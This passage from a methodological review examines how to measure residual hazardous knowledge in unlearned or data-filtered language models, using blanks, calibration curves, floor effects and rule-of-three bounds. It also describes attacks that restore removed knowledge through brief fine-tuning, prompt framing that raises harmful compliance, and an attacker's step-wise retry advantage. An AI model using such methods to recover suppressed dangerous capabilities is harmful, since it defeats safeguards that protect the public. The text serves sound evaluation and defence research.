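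| 1,076 questions without options | Unfiltered | 11.9 | 6.1 | 51% |
| All 1,273 questions | Unfiltered | 12.9 | 6.4 | 50% |
| 868 robust questions | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 30.0 | 7.5 | 25% |

The second row compares the models question by question, as Miller advises. Unlike a blank that only guesses, a real blank tends to be right where the wording or general biology helps, and another model often benefits from the same questions. If r is the correlation between the two models' results on the same question, the standard deviation of the difference in their scores is

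√(2p(1−p)(1−r)/n)

The table assumes r = 0.5 for illustration. Maiwald and colleagues use paired differences for their protein models, comparing the filtered and unfiltered versions on each laboratory dataset. Pairing may help less with unlearned models, because the noise that RMU introduces may make a treated model's answers very different from a blank's.

The full set of 1,273 questions separates the unfiltered model from the strongly filtered one better than the robust set does, even though it includes all 405 guessable questions. The gap between the two models on those questions is 24 points, nearly three times the gap on the rest. Larger models can guess the answers from the options partly because the options contain biology. In one published example, about an influenza virus enzyme, only one option correctly describes what the enzyme does, so a model that knows virology can recognise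 it without reading the question. Removing such questions lowers the score of a model that never had the knowledge, but it also removes many of the questions on which knowledge made the most difference.

Testing a more capable model lowers the limit further, because the model has more knowledge to lose. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores 64.63% on the robust questions. The last row assumes that a filtered version would still score 34.68%, which is probably too low for a better-trained model. If the filtered version scored 45% instead, the limit would be about 40% of the gap. The gap does seem to grow as models improve. Marosi and Antal found that filtered models fall further behind their unfiltered counterparts, as did Maiwald and colleagues.

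The treated Zephyr-7B's 31.2% on the full set counted as a detection against a blank at 25%, but it is almost nine points below the strongly filtered model's score. The comparison is rough because the two models were trained differently. Scoring below the blank also doesn't show that the treated model has less hazardous knowledge than the filtered one, since RMU may well disrupt the shortcuts and the ordinary biology too. O'Brien and colleagues saw something similar when they applied circuit breaking, another unlearning method that scrambles activations, to their unfiltered model. The resulting model scored lower than the filtered models on the lettered questions but slightly higher on the cloze test.

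### Substitutes for a true blank

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) describe the gold standard as comparison with a model retrained without the unwanted material, but testers can rarely obtain such a model. *Position* (2026), which criticizes researchers' loose use of the term "machine unlearning", therefore recommends using the strongest reasonable substitute and stating which model it is. Some of the usual substitutes overestimate the retrained model's score, and others underestimate it.

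| Blank | Likely error in the background score |
|---|---|
| Model retrained without the material | Small, if the list of material is complete |
| Filtered model | Too high if documents leak through, too low if the filter also removes neighbouring subjects |
| Smaller or weaker model | Usually too low, because it also reasons and takes tests less well |
| Model never taught a set of invented facts | Accurate for those facts, but hard to apply to real knowledge |
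| The same model, shown options without questions | Too high if it recognises true statements, too low if it needs the question to reason |

Cosma and Finke (2026), in *RULER*, worked with small networks and ten tables of data on subjects such as income and credit, which made retraining practical. One of their tests predicts whether a record was in the training data, and in theory it should be right half the time for records that were not. When they retrained a network without 1% of a set of German credit records, the test was right about the missing records 70% of the time. A tester who expected 50% would have wrongly concluded that the network retained information about those records. Cosma and Finke also gave each original network and its retrained partner the same random seed, and they compared pairs of retrained networks with each other to confirm that their main measure is zero when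 no trace of the removed data remains.

For a large language model, the same procedure requires a second full training run. One of O'Brien and colleagues' runs took about 15,600 hours of processor time on Nvidia H100 chips, for a model far smaller than frontier models. A frontier developer would have to repeat a much larger run, and all the fine-tuning after it, for a model it does not intend to release. According to Rathi and Radford, most frontier developers already filter their data to some degree, but a developer can't use its filtered model as the blank because that is the model being tested. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the developers who had mentioned filtering gave precise details of what they removed or how they judged the result.

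A filtered model is the next best choice, although *DETER* (2026) points out that choosing which documents to remove is only a proxy for controlling what the model will learn from the rest. A stricter filter reduces leaks but also removes more knowledge of other subjects. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes two filters for removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. The weak one drops only articles labelled as biology, while the strong one also drops medicine, chemistry and earth science, because those articles are the most likely to contain some biology. The strong filter produces a cleaner blank for biology but a poor match for any model that knows chemistry. O'Brien and colleagues' filter had a milder form of this problem, since it discarded articles about the economic effects of COVID-19.

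A smaller model is much easier to obtain, but small size does not reliably indicate that a model lacks the knowledge. Gemma-3 4B has fewer parameters than the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model but scores 52.42% on the robust questions, nine points more. Marosi and Antal match models better by comparing a filtered and an unfiltered model at the point in training where both predict all other text equally well, so that a difference on the withheld subject does not merely reflect a difference in general ability.

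A model can learn TOFU's invented author biographies only through fine-tuning, so the model before fine-tuning is an almost perfect blank (a model that never had the knowledge). *ICCU* (2026) contrasts this with WMDP, where the hazardous knowledge overlaps heavily with ordinary pretraining text and a model can learn it without fine-tuning. Little else that a model knows would help it answer questions about an invented author. A blank for hazardous biology can draw on genetics, medicine and chemistry, which is much of the reason its score is uncertain.

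Showing a model the options without the question takes very little work and uses the same weights that a developer plans to release, but the score is hard to interpret. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined how twelve reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, succeed in this setting. The models used shallow patterns, but they also recalled facts and eliminated options, so part of the measured background was knowledge. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compared 27 models on 15 sets of questions and found that multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to other performance if the models reasoned only before they saw the options. A tester could have both the blank and the treated model reason only at that stage, which should reduce the background rather than just estimate it.

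### Knowledge that belongs on both sides

Choosing a blank also means deciding which questions an ideally treated model should still answer. Hu and colleagues give the example of someone who asks whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. Botox is botulinum toxin, which could also serve as a weapon, so the question fits both the forget set and the retain set. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) mentions a forget set that may cover even definitions of COVID-19. By the standard in *Position*, unlearning should not suppress anything that the reference model can do. A model that learned ordinary medicine but nothing about weapons would answer questions about Botox for migraines and the definition of COVID-19, so a treated model that fails them has lost more than it should.

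Putting forget-set terms in unrelated questions also reveals differences between an unlearned model and one that never had the knowledge. Hu and colleagues took questions from MMLU and replaced wrong options with terms common in the forget set. In one abstract algebra question, a wrong number became "Mpro", the name of a viral enzyme. The right answer stayed the same, but some unlearned models answered incorrectly or at random. A model that had never been trained on virology would have no obvious reason to do worse because of the word.

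The forget set probably doesn't teach the answers to most of WMDP's cybersecurity questions. *SHRED* (2026) checked whether a longer word from each correct answer appears anywhere in the forget documents. It does for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions. Of five cybersecurity matches examined by hand, four were coincidences, such as a question about password storage that matched because a document contained the word "specially". From this tiny sample, the paper estimates that the documents teach the answers to perhaps 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions. One question requires working out what number a short program prints, which a model can do if it knows how to program. A model retrained without the documents would probably score almost as well on the cybersecurity test as the original. It would therefore be a suitable blank for checking whether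 the documents were removed, but useless for checking whether the skill was.

Some questions may not test dangerous knowledge. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that 20 of the 128 cybersecurity questions in a hand-rated sample were harmless. The model in that study, Gemma 2 9B, scored 58% before unlearning. If it kept that accuracy on the harmless questions and guessed on the rest, it would score about 30%. If it answered every harmless question correctly, it would score 37%. A developer who continued unlearning until the score fell to 25%, the level expected from guessing, would therefore also remove harmless knowledge.

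## Calibration with models whose residual knowledge is known

A blank shows what score to expect from a model without the knowledge. To estimate how much knowledge a higher score reflects, a tester also needs to know how the score rises as more of the knowledge is present. Chemists measure this kind of relationship with a calibration curve. They add known amounts of a substance to blank samples, measure each sample and plot the readings against the amounts. They then use the curve to convert an unknown sample's reading into an amount.

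Removal tests usually report a score without measuring how much knowledge remains. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trained models from scratch without text that a classifier had flagged as harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to random guessing, but the share of knowledge removed may be different. If a handful of documents teach most of what the test covers, a model could miss nine tenths of the documents and lose only a third of its score. Or all the hazardous knowledge may be gone, and the model may be using ordinary science to answer the questions it still gets right. The earlier comparison of the filtered and unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* models had a similar weakness, because it assumed that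 scores rise in proportion to knowledge.

### Building the curve

The laboratory procedure carries over to language models in five steps:

1. The developer divides the forget material at random and trains models on, say, 0%, 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of it, keeping the rest of the training data the same.
2. At each dose the developer trains several models from different seeds, and gives all of them the same fine-tuning as the model under test.
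3. Someone else tests the models under code names, without knowing their doses.
4. The tester sets the limit of blank from the models at 0% and plots every other model's score against its dose.
5. The limit of detection is the lowest dose at which 95% of models score above the limit of blank, provided that higher doses do at least as well.

The code names matter most for tests that depend on the tester's effort, because someone who knows that a model contains the knowledge will probably keep trying new prompts for longer. The test will then look more sensitive than it is when testers expect a model to be clean. The model at 100% also serves as a positive control, since a tester who finds nothing in it can't conclude much from finding nothing in other models.

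Showing that a dose is detected at least 95% of the time takes many models. If all ten models at some dose score above the limit of blank, the true detection rate could still be as low as 74%, because at that rate all ten would score above the limit 5% of the time. Ruling out any rate below 95% with the same confidence takes 59 models without a miss. Fitting a smooth curve through all the doses takes fewer models, but the result then depends on choosing the right shape for the curve. Fine-tuning copies of one blank model on different doses takes far less compute than pretraining each model separately, although knowledge added so late may behave differently from knowledge acquired in pretraining.

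Li and colleagues, O'Brien and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues all reported removal results without a full curve of this kind, and no other published removal claim seems to include one. Researchers have more often checked their tests at the two ends of the curve, using models that were trained on the knowledge and models that were not. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) measures how well each test separates 30 models trained on the facts in a forget set from 30 trained on similar data without those facts. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) applies the same kind of check to tests for models that also process images.

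The usual result of such a check is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen model with the knowledge scores higher than a randomly chosen model without it. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) compares 20 tests, the best of which has an AUC of 0.971. That is a good result for models that learned the whole forget set, but it doesn't show how well the test would do on a model that had learned a tenth of it.

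### Partial curves from pretraining

*Beyond Data Filtering* contains the closest thing to a calibration curve. Its main subject is a training method that confines what a model learns about a chosen topic to a small group of weights, which the developer then sets to zero. To measure how much leaks into the other weights, the researchers trained ordinary models on children's stories in English plus increasing amounts of Spanish stories, and plotted the loss on Spanish text against the number of Spanish tokens. A treated model that had seen 144 million Spanish tokens not labelled for removal had the same loss as an ordinary model trained on 965,000, or 0.7% as many.

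The 965,000 figure may be too low. Setting weights to zero can make a model assign far too little probability to Spanish words, which raises the loss even if the model retains some knowledge of Spanish. The researchers correct for this elsewhere in the paper by adjusting the model's output probabilities, but they didn't do so for the curve. Their models also had at most 64 million parameters, far too few for a test like WMDP, so the curve covers only text prediction. It also has no detection limit, because estimating one would require several models at each dose.

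In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) got many doses out of one training run. They inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the pretraining data of one- and eight-billion-parameter models, and randomly chose whether each text would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Texts with zero copies serve as the blank for the others. This works for separate items, such as one person's biography, but less well for a field like virology, where what a model learns from one text helps it with the next.

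The smallest dose that Wei and colleagues could detect depended on the test. In an eight-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, the loss on Wikipedia passages was measurably lower after four copies, but a test of whether the model could continue a passage word for word showed a difference only from 16 copies. The direction of a question also mattered. After training on chat logs, the models did little better than guessing when they had to match a username to one of ten personality descriptions. When they had to match a description to one of ten usernames, their best accuracy was 34%, for chats that had appeared 64 times.

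### Viral proteins removed in nested sets

Maiwald and colleagues, a group that includes researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, varied how much training data they removed. Their protein language models learn to predict hidden amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, from the rest of the sequence. The full training data contained about 49.5 million protein sequences. They filtered it in four ways, each removing everything the narrower filters removed.

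| Tier | Removed from training | Sequences removed | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| 2 | Virus families that infect animals, plants or other complex organisms | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| 1 | All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| 0 | All viruses and similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

They trained models at five sizes on the full data and on each filtered version, but skipped tiers 2 and 3 at the largest size. One test measured the loss on 5,161 viral proteins that no model had trained on. Another compared the predicted effects of mutations with the effects measured in 31 laboratory datasets on viral proteins. Its score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts the mutations in the measured order and 0 if its order is unrelated to the measured one. The next table compares the tier 1 models with unfiltered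 models of the same size.

| Parameters | Increase in loss on viral proteins | Change in correlation for viral mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 |

The increase in loss was statistically significant at every size, but the change in correlation was significant only for the two largest models. A tester using only the mutation test would have found no significant difference between a 150-million-parameter model trained on viruses and one that was not. Performance on other proteins barely changed. Also removing the similar non-viral proteins made almost no difference to the two smallest models, but at three billion parameters it raised the loss on viral proteins by another 0.086, half the size of the first increase. The largest models had apparently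 learned a good deal about viruses from these similar proteins.

These tiers make a poor calibration curve because they differ in the kind of material they remove as well as the amount. Tier 3 leaves 87% of the viral sequences in the training data, yet at 650 million parameters it raised the average loss on viral proteins by 0.102, which is 82% of the increase from removing all viruses. A curve based on the share of viral sequences kept would therefore show a model trained on 87% of them as nearly equivalent to one trained on none.

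Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, contributed about 77.5% of the increase in loss under tier 1 in the three-billion-parameter model (counting only families with at least 20 test sequences). They make up about 3% of the viral training sequences and 18% of the viral test sequences. The unfiltered model predicted retroviruses much better than any other family, so its predictions for them had more room to worsen. Similarly, in the mutation test, the correlation fell by 0.342 on the six retrovirus datasets but by only 0.018 on nine datasets for the family that includes influenza. A developer worried about influenza would therefore learn very little from the average change of −0.124.

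The mutation test also has a high detection limit. The p-value Maiwald and colleagues report for the largest model implies a standard error of about 0.03. With the usual 5% error rates, the test would reliably detect only differences of about 0.10 or more, which is 80% of the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models. That figure leaves out variation between training runs, since they trained only one model for each combination of size and data. The filtering's durability is a separate question, and they restored the lost performance for under $80 by fine-tuning on viral proteins.

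### Filtering medical text token by token

Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens, because a document on another subject may contain a few sentences about medicine. A classifier estimated how likely each token was to be medical. In one version, the model could still read tokens that scored above a threshold but was not trained to predict them. In a stricter version, a placeholder replaced those tokens.

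Moving the filtering threshold changes the dose of medical knowledge a model receives. Rathi and Radford trained a 521-million-parameter model at each of several thresholds, which filtered between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss on medical text, filtering tokens damaged the model's predictions of biology text less than filtering whole documents. The percentages are hard to use as doses of medical knowledge because they count every filtered token, and the more aggressive settings catch a lot of harmless text. The medical text left in the training data is also not a random sample, since it is the part that was hardest for the classifier to recognise.

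Their second series varied the size of the model from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and expressed the effect of filtering in computation. They first trained unfiltered models of increasing size and plotted the loss on medical text against the computation that each had used. For a filtered model trained with computation C_f, they found the amount C_b at which the unfiltered curve reaches the same medical loss. The slowdown is then

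slowdown = C_f / C_b

For the largest model, document filtering caused a slowdown of about 30-fold, and the stricter form of token filtering caused one of more than 7,000-fold. This means the token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the computation. The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filtering.

The curve probably does not reach a slowdown of 7,000. Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text, so computation grew with roughly the square of model size, and their smallest model therefore used about 1/900 of the computation of the largest. To get 7,000, they apparently had to extend the line well past its last point, whereas a chemist would measure a weaker standard. *Beyond Data Filtering* uses the same conversion and has a milder version of the problem. Its treated model matched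 an ordinary one with about 1% of the computation, but the smallest model on the curve had used about 2%. In both cases it is safer to say that the slowdown is larger than the curve can measure.

### Units for what remains

The measured effect of the same kind of removal, token filtering, depends heavily on the unit. The 7,000-fold slowdown is one measure. On open-ended medical questions, another language model graded the filtered models' answers as about ten times less correct, and the same models' exam scores were close to chance.

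The share of facts that a model still knows is the easiest unit of residual knowledge to understand, and a tester can set it to a known value by teaching a model some facts and withholding others. But it weights all facts equally, so a model that has lost the one step an attacker can't look up scores the same as a model that has lost a trivial detail. It also doesn't measure skill in using the facts.

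A developer can easily count training tokens and control their number exactly. But a model can learn very different amounts from the same number of tokens, as the retroviruses show. How much it learns also depends on the rest of the training data. Wei and colleagues found that a model memorizes a text less well when the same number of copies is spread through a larger dataset.

Losses are easier to compare when converted to the amount of training computation needed to reach them. *Beyond Data Filtering* points out that lowering the loss from 10 to 9 takes far less training than lowering it from 3 to 2, so equal changes in loss do not represent equal amounts of learning. However, the converted measure still depends on how well the model predicts text, which includes style and common phrases as well as dangerous content. It also changes whenever someone finds a more efficient way to train.

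Cost in dollars is a more useful measure for a developer who wants to know what an attacker would have to spend to restore a capability. The estimate of under $80 for the protein models covers processor rental but not finding and preparing the data. Maiwald and colleagues consider this exclusion reasonable for proteins because most of the relevant sequences are public. Training the capability into a perfect blank, a model with no residual knowledge, would also cost money, so the dollar figure does not directly measure what the weights still contain.

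The most relevant unit is the help that a model gives a person, such as how much more often novices complete a laboratory task with the model than without it. This unit leaves out the least, but measuring it requires experiments with people, whose skills vary widely, so a small effect would be hard to detect. The result also depends on what else those people can consult. For protein models, according to Maiwald and colleagues, no benchmarks yet relate a change in loss or correlation to biological risk. The practical compromise is to use two calibrations, as in Currie's radon example, although the one from dose to harm will be much rougher than the other.

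### Whether added knowledge behaves like the original

If a tester calibrates with models that were given known doses of knowledge by fine-tuning, the results may be wrong for other models, because the added knowledge may be easier or harder to find than knowledge that a model picked up over months of pretraining. Chemists face a similar problem, called a matrix effect, in which the rest of a sample (the matrix) changes the reading for the substance they are measuring. The same amount of a drug may give one reading in water and another in blood, and a calibration curve made with water would then give wrong amounts for blood.

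Evidence suggests that when a model sees the inserted texts matters a great deal. Wei and colleagues trained one-billion-parameter models that received the texts only during part of pretraining. The finished model had not memorised texts inserted in the first quarter, but with texts inserted in the last quarter it had memorised more than a model that saw them throughout. Fine-tuning comes after pretraining, so a dose added that way is probably easier to detect than the same dose in pretraining. A developer who calibrates with fine-tuned models would then underestimate the detection limit.

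This may apply more to specific texts than to general knowledge of a subject. When Rathi and Radford left the first 40% of training unfiltered, filtering became about ten times less effective, which suggests that much of the medical knowledge learned early in training survived. *Beyond Data Filtering* also cites evidence that fine-tuning on a subject may teach it less well than pretraining on the same data. In that case, fine-tuned doses would be harder to detect, and the error would be in the opposite direction.

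The format of the added material can even reverse the curve. Wei and colleagues inserted questions from WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, in multiple-choice format. When they tested the models in fill-in-the-blank format, accuracy on those questions fell as the number of inserted copies rose. A tester who relied on this combination of formats would mistake the most exposed models for the least exposed.

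Calibration facts can be added under conditions that resemble pretraining, much as chemists match the matrix by preparing their standards in blank blood instead of water. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a way to do this that takes fairly little compute. The researchers continued pretraining a partly trained model on its original data, inserting new sequences among the ordinary documents at controlled frequencies. Using several paraphrases of each fact would probably also help. In the eight-billion-parameter *Hubble* models, people's details were easier to recover from their names alone after training on many paraphrased biographies than after training on as many exact copies. A developer can also make one calibration curve with facts inserted early in training and another with facts inserted late, then report the higher of the two detection limits.

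Matching is hardest when unlearning has only suppressed a model's knowledge. A calibration curve made from models that show all they know would give an estimate close to zero for such a model. Chemists who suspect that a sample is masking a substance add a known amount of the substance to the sample and check whether the reading rises as it should. A tester could similarly fine-tune the unlearned model and a blank on the same small amount of the relevant material. If only the blank's score rises, the test can't detect even the knowledge that the tester has just added to the unlearned model. If the unlearned model's score rises much more than the blank's, the fine-tuning has probably also restored some of the old knowledge. Equal rises would suggest that the test can detect the added knowledge, but the old knowledge could still be suppressed in a way that the new knowledge is not.

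## Scores at the floor and tasks that never succeed

A calibration curve can convert a score into an amount of knowledge only where the score rises with knowledge, and at the bottom of many tests it doesn't. Models with no knowledge, a little knowledge, or a lot of knowledge they can't express may all get the same minimum score. Test designers call this a floor effect. The floor is about 25% on a four-option exam and zero successes on a task that a model either completes or fails. Repeated failures on such a task don't show how close the model came to completing it.

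### Equal scores from very different models

Ataee and Triantafillou applied twelve unlearning methods to each of four models and then tried to restore the knowledge. For eleven of the methods, they fine-tuned the treated models with five passes through 50 documents from the forget set. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) train a model to disfavour text from the forget set. The general questions are all MMLU questions except those on virology, college biology and computer security.

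| Method | WMDP biology, before attack | WMDP biology, after attack | General questions, before attack | General questions, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive RMU | 26.9% | 68.7% | 61.4% | 64.6% |
| RMU | 32.9% | 69.4% | 64.7% | 64.6% |
| NPO | 52.9% | 69.4% | 62.9% | 64.7% |
| DPO | 64.1% | 69.8% | 64.1% | 65.7% |
| Gradient difference | 24.7% | 27.2% | 24.0% | 25.7% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7% | 24.7% | 26.8% | 28.7% |

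The untreated model scored 69.8% on the biology questions and 65.7% on the general ones. Before the attack, the biology scores of the first four models spanned 37 points. Afterwards, all four were within about a point of the untreated model's score. The methods that had looked best showed the largest rebounds because their models had started with the lowest scores. Those low scores reflected how strongly each method had changed the model's answers and did not show how much knowledge could still be recovered.

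Zephyr-7B also scored near the floor after RMU, with 27.4% on biology and 25.5% on cybersecurity. The cybersecurity score is about what guessing would produce. The attack raised the average of the two scores by 27.8 points, to within half a point of the untreated model's average. Because the attack trained the models on hazardous texts, they may have learned some of the answers afresh. But the RMU version of Llama answered about 460 more biology questions correctly after training on just 50 documents, and it is unlikely to have learned most of those answers from them.

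Adaptive RMU and gradient ascent were only 2.2 points apart before the attack, a difference that chance could easily produce on 1,273 questions, but they were 44 points apart afterwards. The general questions explain this gap, because they show that gradient ascent had damaged the whole model so badly that it could no longer answer questions on any subject. Ataee and Triantafillou attribute its lack of recovery to this collapse. A tester who looked only at the biology scores would have judged gradient ascent the most durable removal method.

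The raw counts are a further sign of collapse. The models treated with gradient ascent and gradient difference both answered 314 biology questions and 528 cybersecurity questions correctly. Two models guessing independently would match on both counts less than once in 1,000 times. The most likely explanation is that both models chose the same letter for every question, in which case 24.7% is the share of questions whose correct answer is that letter. A tester can check for this in minutes by counting how often a model chooses each letter, or by shuffling the options and running the exam again.

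In one case the attack partly repaired a broken model. Gradient ascent had reduced Zephyr-7B's score on the general questions to 26.3%, and fine-tuning on the 50 documents raised it to 54.5%, compared with 60.4% for the untreated model. The average score on the hazardous questions also rose, from 24.5% to 41.0%, but this is poor evidence that the attack revived hazardous knowledge in particular, because the model had regained its general ability to answer questions. The repair does show that a model can score at the floor and still have the knowledge being tested. Documents about pathogens and hacking don't teach history or law, so the model's knowledge of those subjects must have been in the weights while it scored no better than guessing.

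### A low rate of compliance

Testers can also ask for dangerous help directly and count how often the model provides it. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) describes an unlearning method meant to spare legitimate science. The method records the model's activations on harmless questions from the same field as the hazardous ones, then allows only weight changes that barely affect those activations.

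On Qwen3.5-4B, one version of the method reduced harmful compliance, the share of dangerous requests that the model fulfils, by 92%, from 17.9% to 1.5%. When Ronchetti placed one legitimate scientific example before each request, the untreated model complied 37.4% of the time and the treated model 15.8%, a fall of only 58%. The treated model's 1.5% score on plain requests was almost at the floor and did not measure how much of the capability a slightly better prompt would bring out.

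Scores on knowledge tests may barely change. A second version of the method, which edits the weights in a single step without training, lowered Gemma-3-4B's accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions from 41.1% to 39.1%. The drop is little more than sampling error on 1,987 questions, and the remaining accuracy is far above guessing.

Compliance can fall without a drop in multiple-choice accuracy, because a model needs more than knowledge to comply. It must also be disposed to help and able to write a coherent answer. If compliance drops to nearly zero but the model still picks the right answers on an exam, the unlearning has only suppressed the knowledge. If both scores drop to the floor, the tester also has to check the model's answers to harmless questions, because a broken model would get the same scores.

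### Tasks with many steps

A single number for a long task can hide a great deal of skill. Suppose that a task has ten steps, that a model gets each step right half the time, and that one mistake ruins the attempt. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the task is

0.5¹⁰ = 1/1,024

or about once in 1,000 attempts. The chance of seeing at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − 1/1,024)ⁿ, which reaches 95% only at 3,067 attempts. The next table repeats the calculation for other levels of skill.

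| Success at each step | Success at all ten steps | Attempts for a 95% chance of seeing one success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 3,067 |
| 60% | 0.6% | 494 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 105 |
| 80% | 11% | 27 |
| 90% | 35% | 7 |

Now suppose that unlearning lowers a model's success rate at each step from 90% to 50%. Its success rate on the whole task falls from 35% to 0.1%, and a tester who makes 100 attempts will see no successes 91% of the time. That result looks like complete removal, although the model's success rate at each step has fallen by less than half.

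An attacker who can tell whether each step of a task has worked may need far fewer tries than a tester who repeats the whole task. If a task has ten steps and the model succeeds at each one half the time, the tester needs about 1,000 attempts on average to see one success. The attacker can repeat each step until it works, which takes about 20 tries in total. Checking a step is often quick in computer security, where the attacker can run the code, but in biology a single check may take weeks in a laboratory.

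The assumption that steps are independent also matters. If the model lacks an essential piece of information, it will fail every time at the step that requires it, so repeating the attempt helps neither the tester nor the attacker.

### Ways to measure below the floor

One remedy is to give partial credit for each step completed before the first mistake. A model with 50% success per step completes one step on average, while a model with 90% completes 5.9, so a few dozen attempts are enough to distinguish them. But most of the score then comes from the early steps. The weaker model reaches the sixth step in only one attempt out of 32, so we learn almost nothing about its skill from that step on. If the dangerous part of the task comes last, a model could also earn a respectable score for preparation that any chemistry student could manage.

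The tester can instead start the model at each of the ten steps, with correct results for all the earlier ones. Twenty-five tries per step, or 250 in all, are enough to measure each step's success rate to within about 10 percentage points. Multiplying the ten rates gives an estimate for the whole task that is typically within a factor of two, and this takes far less work than 3,067 full attempts. The design is biased because the model never has to cope with its own earlier mistakes. The model also receives hazardous intermediate results that an attacker might not have.

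Another remedy is to compute the probability the model assigns to a correct answer instead of sampling answers. A single calculation can reveal a probability of one in a million. Loss, the negative logarithm of such probabilities, was also the more sensitive measure in the calibration studies by Wei and colleagues and by Maiwald and colleagues. However, the tester has to choose one wording of the answer, and a model that has learned the fact may assign a higher probability to a different wording.

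The problem is much worse for unlearned models, because many unlearning methods directly lower these probabilities. Ataee and Triantafillou measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among at each point in a text. DPO raised the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B on the forget documents by a factor of about 10³¹. Judged by its probabilities alone, the model would have seemed to know nothing about the subject, yet it still answered 64.1% of the biology questions correctly.

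The most direct approach is brute force, where the tester keeps sampling until the model succeeds and estimates the success rate from the average number of attempts per success. A single success gives only a very rough estimate. Waiting for ten reduces the typical error to about a third of the true rate, but if the model succeeds once in 1,024 attempts, that takes around 10,000 attempts, which is too many to grade by hand. An automatic grader that wrongly accepts one failure in 1,000 would report about as many false successes as real ones.

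Brute force also makes it less clear what counts as one attempt. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), which sets out a protocol for auditing AI research agents, treats the whole process of making many tries and selecting the best as a single trial. The same rule makes sense for attackers. If an attacker would realistically generate 100 answers and test them all, the relevant success rate is the rate per batch of 100. One right answer among 100 is much less useful to an attacker who can't tell which one it is.

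Finally, the tester can use easier tasks. A three-step version of the earlier task has a success rate of 12.5%, so 23 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. But someone then has to show that success on the short task predicts success on the long one. Easier tasks also tend to depend on knowledge that the developer meant to keep. A blank would complete many of them, so a high score would no longer indicate that hazardous knowledge remains.

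### What a run of failures rules out

Suppose that a model succeeds with probability p on each of n independent attempts. The chance that every attempt fails is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the largest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with n failures, a tester sets this chance to 5% and solves for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the equation becomes np ≈ −ln 0.05. Since −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3, the upper bound is approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. This is a 95% confidence bound because, if the true rate were any higher, n failures in a row would occur less than 5% of the time.

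*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to tests in which researchers try to provoke harmful outputs. Zero harmful outputs in 520 trials, the number of prompts in the widely used AdvBench set, puts the rate below 0.57%, or about one in 174. Zero in 2,100 trials puts it below 0.14%, or one in 701. Bounding a rate at 1% takes 299 failures in a row for 95% confidence, and 459 for the 99% confidence that *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* requires.

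The same formula gives the chance that an unsafe model passes. If a model's true rate of harmful output is 0.1%, it will produce no harmful output on a suite of 313 prompts 73% of the time. Getting that chance below 5% takes 2,995 prompts. At a true rate of 1%, 299 prompts are enough, and Kaur found that seven of eight widely used suites have at least that many. Passing such a suite is therefore quite informative about common kinds of harm, provided the prompts are independent and resemble what users will ask.

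For long tasks, the bound can be weak. Zero successes in 520 attempts at the ten-step task above would still be compatible with a 60% success rate at every step, and zero in ten attempts would be compatible with 87%.

### How well a test separates capable and incapable models

Kaur argues that the number of trials is less important than how differently capable and incapable models behave in each one. Let q₁ be the probability that a test procedure succeeds on a model with the capability, and q₀ the probability that it succeeds on a model without it. In a removal test, the tester can estimate q₁ from a positive control and q₀ from a blank. The evidence in one failure is

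κ = |log₂[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]|

measured in bits, where each bit halves the odds that the model is capable. If the trials are independent, n failures provide nκ bits.

In Kaur's invented examples, a procedure that succeeds on 90% of capable models and 10% of incapable ones yields 3.17 bits from a single failure, which cuts the odds that the model is capable by a factor of nine. A fixed set of prompts that succeeds 0.1% of the time on an unsafe model and 0.05% of the time on an acceptable one needs about 4,400 failures to provide as much evidence. A procedure that succeeds on 90% of both kinds of model has a κ of zero despite its high success rate. Kaur notes that laboratories often build models suitable as positive controls but almost never report how often their procedure succeeds on them.

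The measure also shows that a clean result can be good evidence that the full capability is gone, yet practically no evidence against a partial one. In the ten-step task, assume again that a blank never succeeds. A model with the full capability, at 90% success per step, completes the task 35% of the time, so ten failures cut the odds of facing such a model by a factor of 73. For a model with a partial capability, at 50% success per step, ten failures cut the odds by only 1%.

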